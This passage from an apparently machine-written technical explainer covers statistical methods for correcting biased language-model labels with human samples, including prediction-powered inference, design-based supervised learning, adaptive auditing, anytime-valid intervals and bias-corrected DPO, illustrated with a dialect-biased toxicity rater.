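Sometimes researchers must also train the rater on the same small sample. A rater usually makes fewer errors on texts it was trained on, so measuring its errors on those texts would make the correction too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) handles this by training on part of the human labels, measuring errors on the rest, and rotating the parts. This gives more precise estimates than setting aside some labels only for training.

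### A human sample from the wrong domain

A developer might already have 400 human labels from the source domain, where the rater's false-alarm rate is 8%, and use those instead. Suppose 10% of the source texts are offensive, as in the new domain. The rater's average there is only $0.9 \times 0.08 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 6.2$ points too high. Subtracting 6.2 from 29.7 gives an estimate that centers on 23.5%, more than twice the true share.

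| Labels used | Estimate centers on | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machine labels, no correction | 29.7% | 0.005 |
| 400 human labels from the target domain, no rater | 10% | 0.015 |
| Both, original method | 10% | 0.022 |
| Both, best weight | 10% | 0.0135 |
| Original method, 400 human labels from the source domain | 23.5% | 0.015 |

Taking the human-labeled sample from the source domain also makes the original method look more precise, because the rater makes fewer errors there. A typical 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 26%, and more human labels from the source domain would narrow it around the wrong answer. A tuned weight would reduce the error, but the estimate would still center on about 17%.

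The human sample therefore has to come from the domain the rater is labeling. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) make this a condition of their method in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, and warn that the correction can otherwise be biased unless the developer reweights the sample. Reweighting could work in this example, since the rater treats each dialect the same way in both domains and only the mix changes. But only about 40 of the 400 source comments would be in the minority dialect, and each would have to count six times. Reweighting the old labels also cannot correct for concept shift.

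### Choosing which texts people label

So far, every text has had the same chance of getting a human label. Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, lets those chances differ as long as the developer knows them. It gives every text an adjusted label:

$$\tilde Y_i = M_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - M_i)$$

For each text $i$, $M_i$ is the machine label, $Y_i$ is the human label, and $\pi_i$ is the preset probability that a person labels the text. $S_i$ is 1 if a person labels it and 0 otherwise. Texts without a human label keep the machine label. Each error a person finds counts $1/\pi_i$ times, to account for similar errors in texts that nobody checked. In the full method, $M_i$ is instead a prediction from a small model that learns from the human labels how to adjust the rater's output.

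The averages are right however biased the rater is, because of how the developer chose the sample. Researchers can also use the adjusted labels in a regression, for example to test whether offensive comments are more common on one platform than another. On 18 social-science tasks, the method had little bias, and its 95% intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time.

Every text's probability of being selected for human labeling must be known and above zero. If moderators in the running example check only the texts the rater flags, they can correct its false alarms but can't find its misses, so they will estimate that 9% of texts are offensive when the true figure is 10%. User complaints are also an unsuitable sample, because nobody knows how likely each text was to draw a complaint.

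Within those limits, deliberately choosing which texts people label can save a lot of work. People would call about 30% of the flagged texts offensive but only 1.4% of the unflagged ones, so the developer learns more from a human label on a flagged text. A random sample of 400 would contain about 119 flagged texts. The most efficient split is about 250 flagged and 150 unflagged, which lowers the standard error from 0.0135 to 0.011. Without the rater, the developer would need human labels on about 735 randomly chosen texts to reach that precision.

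Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, derive the general rule that the chance of a person checking a text should be proportional to how uncertain the human label is, given everything known about the text beforehand, with a minimum chance for every text. Their method learns this uncertainty from the human labels as they arrive. In a simulation, it needed 10.4% fewer labels than checking texts at random. Checking texts the machine judges were unsure about was no better than random, and checking texts they disagreed on was much worse. Disagreement between models is therefore better suited to finding disputed texts than to estimating an average.

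Keeping the rater's probabilities can also reduce the number of human labels needed. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had three recent language models give a probability for each category, then compared corrections that used those probabilities with ones that used only the most likely category. Using the probabilities made the corrected regression results more accurate in all nine combinations of model and dataset, reducing error by 3–21% when they went directly into the correction and by 1–4% when a small model adjusted them first. Without any human labels, using the probabilities helped in only five of the nine combinations.

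A developer with several domains also has to divide the human labels among them. Ye and colleagues use a classical rule from survey sampling. For domain $q$, let $A_q$ be the variation in human labels that remains after the best-weighted machine labels have explained what they can, $w_q$ the domain's importance and $c_q$ the cost of a label. The number of human labels should be proportional to

$$\sqrt{w_q A_q / c_q}$$

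Suppose one domain has the 23% false-alarm rate and another has 5%, with everything else equal. Then $A$ is about 0.073 in the first and 0.040 in the second, so 800 labels should be split into about 460 and 340. In practice, $A$ is unknown at the start, so Ye and colleagues estimate it as labels come in and collect the next label wherever it could plausibly reduce the error most. On a survey of 68 questions, where a language model had predicted each person's answers, their method matched the error of an even split with at most 4.5% fewer human labels. In a simulation with larger differences between tasks, the reduction reached 22.7%. An even split is therefore a reasonable default unless the domains differ greatly in difficulty, importance or cost.

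### Audits that can stop at any time

Developers often check an audit's results as they arrive and stop once the results seem clear enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval's 5% chance of missing the true value applies to a single check planned in advance. Checking after every batch of labels gives developers many chances to stop at a misleading interval.

Gao and colleagues construct intervals that remain valid however often the developer checks the results. Their method gives each possible value of the true average an imaginary gambler, who starts with one dollar and bets against that value before each new result. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The developer rules out every value whose gambler has reached 20 dollars, and the remaining values form the interval.

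In one test, the team found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the preferences of Arena users about 62% of the time. Their method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 points wide, while the next best method that allows early stopping needed about 1,100. On news headlines labeled for misinformation, their method needed 616 labels and the next best needed 742.

Being able to stop early requires more human labels, though. A developer who fixed the sample size in advance could get a 10-point interval for the Arena question from about 360 random human labels, without any machine labels. Stopping at any time is most useful when nobody knows beforehand how much precision a decision will need. The method also assumes that the texts keep coming from the same population and that the human labels have no errors. If a site's users change during the audit, the guarantee no longer holds.

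### How often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied what happens when researchers skip the correction and whether correcting helps. They collected 13 million labels from 18 language models on 37 annotation tasks, including hate speech, political ideology and humor. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and many times with machine labels. They counted a machine-based conclusion as wrong if the machine labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

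Averaged over cases with and without a real difference, labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models about 50%. Random labels would have led to wrong conclusions 53% of the time. GPT-4o's labels showed a false difference in 26% of the cases without a real one. In the cases with a real difference, they missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time.

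The two-dialect rater would produce this kind of error. If 10% of the comments in each dialect are offensive, it flags 13.5% of the standard-dialect comments and 40.5% of the minority-dialect comments. A researcher who trusted these labels would conclude that speakers of the minority dialect are three times as likely to write something offensive.

On one task, some models had an F1 score of 93% but still led to wrong conclusions half the time. On several tasks, the models' errors did more damage than the same number of random errors would have, which fits the theory that consistent errors are the harmful kind. Agreement among the human annotators on a task didn't predict how reliable the conclusions drawn from machine labels would be.

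The team then tried 21 ways of using human labels to prevent wrong conclusions. Replacing some machine labels with human ones, without any correction, still produced false differences 30–38% of the time. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the rate was about 10%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, also reduced false differences sharply, but their rate of missing real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than the uncorrected mixture's. Using 1,000 human labels alone worked best on average, leading to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time. Choosing the most accurate model on the human sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, reduced the rate of wrong conclusions by about four percentage points.

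The small sample may explain why human labels alone did so well. With a few hundred labels, the correction's weight is uncertain, and sampling some texts more often than others can add noise. In large samples, a well-weighted correction should be at least as precise as human labels alone.

These percentages probably overstate the problem for current models, since the strongest models in the study were GPT-4o and open models of that time. Baumann and colleagues also counted any change in statistical significance as a wrong conclusion, so a tiny shift near the threshold could count as an error. But they made the test easier by removing texts on which the annotators disagreed, where value labels are hardest to assign.

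Wang and Li's results with newer models are more favorable. On reports of protest events, regression estimates from uncorrected machine labels had a typical error of 3.4–4.1 percentage points, compared with 4.1–4.4 for design-based supervised learning with 450 human labels and 5.2 for the human labels alone. The machine labels were close enough to the human ones that correcting them added more random error than the bias it removed. A developer needs human labels to check whether this holds for a new task. Even with them, no correction can remove errors that the human labels share with the machine labels, as Wang and Li point out.

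### Why a correct average does not correct each label

Suppose the developer in the running example wants to train a student on the 10,000 target texts. The corrected estimate is that about 1,000 of them are offensive. The rater has flagged 2,970, of which 900 are offensive and 2,070 are false alarms, and it has missed another 100 offensive texts. The developer can't tell from the corrected total which flags to remove.

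The developer could remove flags at random until 1,000 were left. The average would then be right, but about 700 of the remaining flags would still be false alarms, and missed offensive texts would rise from 100 to about 700.

The adjusted labels from design-based supervised learning don't solve this either. If people check a random 400 of the 10,000 texts, each text has a 4% chance of getting a human label, so every error they find counts 25 times. A false alarm they find gets an adjusted label of $1 - 25 = -24$, and a missed offensive text gets 25. Across the whole collection, these extreme values balance the errors that nobody checked. But a score of −24 is meaningless as a description of one text, and a student model flexible enough to memorize its training data would learn it anyway. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* lists both labels for individual documents and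 domain shift as outside the method's scope.

A single correction can also be wrong for every group. Subtracting the average error of 19.7 points from each dialect's flag rate gives −6.2% for the standard dialect and 20.8% for the minority dialect, although the true rate is 10% for both. The developer would need to subtract 3.5 points for the standard dialect and 30.5 for the minority dialect. The developer can do this if the data records each comment's dialect, but there will always be other features that nobody thought to record.

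### Training a student on biased AI feedback

A developer can correct the training process instead of the labels. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this for preference data in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. In their model, the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends on the prompt and both answers. An AI judge has its own probability of preferring that answer, and it is biased wherever the two probabilities differ. The developer has AI labels for a large number of pairs, $N$, and human labels for a smaller number, $n$.

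Let $\ell$ be the penalty that ordinary DPO gives the student for a pair with a certain label. Xia and colleagues replace the average penalty with

$$\frac1N \sum_{\text{AI-labeled pairs}} \ell(\text{AI label}) \;-\; \frac1n \sum_{\text{human-labeled pairs}} w\,\big[\ell(\text{AI label}) - \ell(\text{human label})\big]$$

This has the same form as prediction-powered inference, with penalties in place of labels. The judge also labels the human-labeled pairs, so the second sum measures how much its errors change the penalty. The weight $w$ adjusts for any difference between the models that wrote the answers in the two sets. It is large for a pair that the model behind the AI-labeled set would write often and the model behind the human-labeled set would write rarely. If the same model wrote both sets, $w$ is 1.

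Take pairs with one long and one short answer, where people choose the long one 60% of the time and the judge always does. Let $q$ be the probability that the student assigns to the long answer winning. The AI labels alone give a penalty of $-\log q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$. The judge and the human disagree on 40% of the human-labeled pairs, so with $w = 1$ the corrected penalty is

$$-\log q - 0.4\,\big[-\log q + \log(1-q)\big] = -0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

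This is lowest at $q = 0.6$, the human rate. Simply mixing 20% human labels with 80% AI labels would give $q = 0.92$.

The correction works for any pattern that appears often enough in the human-labeled pairs. If only 1% of pairs involve a certain dialect, 400 human labels include about four of them, and the correction for that dialect will be mostly noise. The correction also doesn't fix individual labels. When a person overrules the judge on a pair, the student can keep lowering the corrected penalty by assigning ever higher probability to the human's choice. A flexible student could do this by memorizing the pair, without learning anything about similar ones.

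The theory rules this out by limiting how flexible the student is and how extreme its scores can get. Under those conditions, Xia and colleagues bound how far the student's expected reward falls below that of the best possible student. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\times(\text{error in } w)\right]$$

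Here $v$ measures the student's flexibility, $\nu$ is how often the judge and people disagree, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the student close to its starting model. The constant $\epsilon$ is a lower bound on the weights and on the starting model's answer probabilities. More AI labels shrink the first term, and more human labels shrink the second. Halving the disagreement rate halves the number of human labels needed to keep the second term the same. The third term shrinks only if the estimate of $w$ improves, no matter how many labels the developer collects.

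The bound also assumes that human choices depend only on the gap between two scores, as in a standard reward model. For a developer entering a new domain, a more important assumption is that people and the judge labeled the same mix of prompts. The weight $w$ corrects for different answers to the same prompt but not for differences in that mix. If people labeled answers to cooking questions and the judge labeled answers to medical ones, the formula would subtract the judge's errors on cooking questions. As with the simple average, the human labels have to come from the domain where the student will learn.

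A second method in the same paper doesn't need the assumption about score gaps. It estimates how often people would prefer the student's answers to those of its starting model, subtracts the judge's weighted average error, and trains the student to raise the corrected estimate. Part of the remaining error is the judge's error multiplied by the error in the weights, so that part is small if either error is small. But the proof that this method makes the best possible use of the data assumes that the judge's probabilities approach people's as the data grows, and a judge with a lasting bias wouldn't meet that condition.

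In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of a dataset's labels to imitate AI feedback, then restored the original labels for 20% of the pairs. In another experiment, a small Qwen model stood in for the biased judge and a larger one for the human. The table shows each student's win rate for the corrected version of DPO.

| Task | Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | Corrected DPO | Ordinary DPO with every label correct |
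|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered most of the loss caused by the bad labels. But the errors in the first three rows were random flips, which are uniform noise that a student can overcome with enough data, not the kind of bias that matters here. The errors in the last row are closer to a real rater's, and there the correction recovered about 60% of the loss, compared with 77–92% in the other rows. The larger Qwen model both supplied the "human" labels and judged the results, so this experiment can't show whether people would prefer the corrected student.

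The experiments also lack a student trained only on the 20% of pairs with correct labels, so it is unclear how much the 80% with only AI labels contributed. The comparison matters because 400 human labels alone gave a better estimate than the original correction did in the running example, and Baumann and colleagues found human labels alone hard to beat.
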